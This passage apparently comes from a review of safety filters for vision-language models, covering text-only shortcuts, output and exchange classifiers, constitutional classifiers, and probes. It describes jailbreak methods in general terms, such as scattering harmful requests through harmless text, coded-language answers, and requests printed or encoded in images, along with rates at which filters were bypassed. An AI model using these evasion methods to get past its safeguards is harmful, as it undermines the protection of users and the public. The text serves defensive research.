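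A high score on an easier benchmark doesn't show that a filter combines text and image. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) describes a test that paired harmful and harmless prompts with the same photographs. A classifier that received a blank grey canvas instead of the photographs, and so had only the wording to go on, still ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless one at least 96% of the time.

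The study's fairer test pairs a safe scene and a hazardous scene with two requests each, one to observe something and one to act. Only acting in the hazardous scene is unsafe. An image-only filter can't tell the two requests about the hazardous scene apart, and a text-only filter can't tell the two scenes apart. Neither can pick out the unsafe combination more than half the time.

Filters that rely on such shortcuts also cause false alarms. *Omni-UBench* (2026) attached instructions like those in multimodal jailbreaks to harmless requests. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a filter, wrongly flagged 37% of these requests, and MiMo-V2.5 flagged 15%. In another test, the researchers replaced all the harmful content with meaningless filler. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B still flagged 87% of these inputs on average, so its high recall on harmful requests is weak evidence that it can detect harm.

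### Checking the answer instead

An output filter doesn't need to work out a disguised request, because the model has already done so.

Azulay and colleagues tested this on the requests they had encoded as symbols in images. Qwen3Guard-Stream-0.6B, a very small text classifier, flagged most of the harmful answers and rarely flagged refusals. The researchers attribute the harmful answers it missed partly to the classifier's size and partly to mistakes in their own labels.

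This is encouraging, but it is an easy case for an output filter. The attack had the model write out the decoded request before answering it, so the filter received the harmful request in plain words. The researchers published no similar result for their other attacks.

Research on prompt injection offers some evidence that separate output checks are hard to get past. Zhang, Guan and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Deep and colleagues, who let an attacker adapt to nine defences. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, while output filtering with fixed rules held. Fixed rules work well when developers can specify exactly what must not appear in an answer, such as a password, but are less useful when a harmful answer could take many forms.

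Some answers are harmful only in combination with the image. In an example from *Compositional Unalignment*, a tired user shares a picture of a railway track, presenting it as a beautiful place. A model whose safety the researchers had deliberately weakened replied that resting there would be calming. The reply also described the track, so a good text filter might have caught it. Without that description, it would have been ordinary advice to rest. An output filter needs the image to detect this kind of harm.

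### Reading the question and answer together

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers show how output filtering has developed, though the tests used only text. Developers train them on synthetic examples generated from written rules about what is allowed. The first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used one classifier for the input and another for the output. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 real conversations. It also increased computation by 23.7%.

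Attackers got past the input classifier by scattering a harmful request through a longer harmless text, and past the output classifier by having the model answer in coded language that made sense only alongside the question. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) responded with an exchange classifier, which reads the question and answer together as the model writes the answer.

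A composed request can create the same problem without any code if the answer refers only to "the item in the picture". Disguising an answer tends to reduce its quality. Two text attacks of this kind cut Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. Saying "the item" instead of naming it probably reduces the quality much less.

The table compares four versions of the system. The compute used is shown relative to the first row. A serious failure is an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

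| System | Computing cost | Serious failures per million attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers, cheap one first | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then a classifier | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The fall in costs and refusals is clearer than the gain in security. Testers found 13 serious failures in 695,000 attempts on the first system, 2 in 226,000 on the second and 1 in 198,000 on the last. If the first two systems were equally secure, the second would do at least this well by luck about a quarter of the time. The ways attacks fail still suggest a real benefit, since coded language is easier to interpret when read alongside the question.

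The last system needs little extra compute because its first stage is a linear probe on the model's own hidden states, and only about 5.5% of traffic goes on to a separate classifier. Cunningham and colleagues also found that combining a probe with a separate classifier improved detection more than combining two separate classifiers, because their mistakes were more independent.

A probe could be useful for images because the hidden states contain whatever the model has inferred from the text and image together. But it can't detect harm that the model doesn't represent. In the tests by Zou and colleagues, probes were much less accurate when the harm was in an image than when it was in text. The tests of constitutional classifiers covered only weapons and reported no results for images, so they don't show how well the classifiers would work on composed requests.

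Checking answers can also delay them, because if a system waits for the whole answer before checking it, the user has to wait too. An exchange classifier avoids most of this delay by checking the answer in batches as the model writes it, but the user may already have received the beginning by the time the classifier detects the harm.

### When each layer relies on the others

A developer may accept a text filter that ignores images because the model refuses most harmful requests anyway. Another may accept a model that often fails to refuse harmful requests printed in images because a filter is supposed to stop them first. Each choice can be reasonable by itself, but a system that combines them can have no protection against these requests.

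Zhang, Guan and colleagues show that a filter's apparent effectiveness can depend on the model behind it. They printed harmful requests in images and placed WildGuard or Llama Guard 3 in front of two models. Qwen3-VL-8B gave harmful answers to 4% of the requests, while Pixtral-12B did so for about 60%, the same as with no filter. Neither filter blocked any of the requests, and Qwen3-VL's low rate came from its own refusals. GuardReasoner-VL, the joint filter, reduced Pixtral's rate to 2%.

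A combined safety score for the filter and the model can hide the filter's failures. On a third model, InternVL3-8B, the system refused all 100 printed requests with a joint filter and 91 with a text-only filter. The joint filter blocked 99 of the 100, but the text-only filter blocked none of the 91, which the model itself refused. If the developer later replaced InternVL3 with a less cautious model, only the system with the joint filter would stay safe against these requests.

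False alarms also add up across layers. In the invented example, the two input filters together block about 3% of harmless requests, and the model may then refuse others just because they include an image. Ambiguous requests are especially hard for an input filter because it has to decide before there is an answer to check. Blocking everything that might be harmful would block many harmless questions, while letting ambiguous requests through leaves the model and the output filter to catch the harmful ones.

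Developers don't need new tests to find out whether a filter or the model stopped a request. When a filter blocks a request, the system normally returns a fixed message and never sends the request to the model. Counting those messages separately from the model's own refusals shows how many requests each stopped. Doing this for composed requests would show whether any filter detects them.
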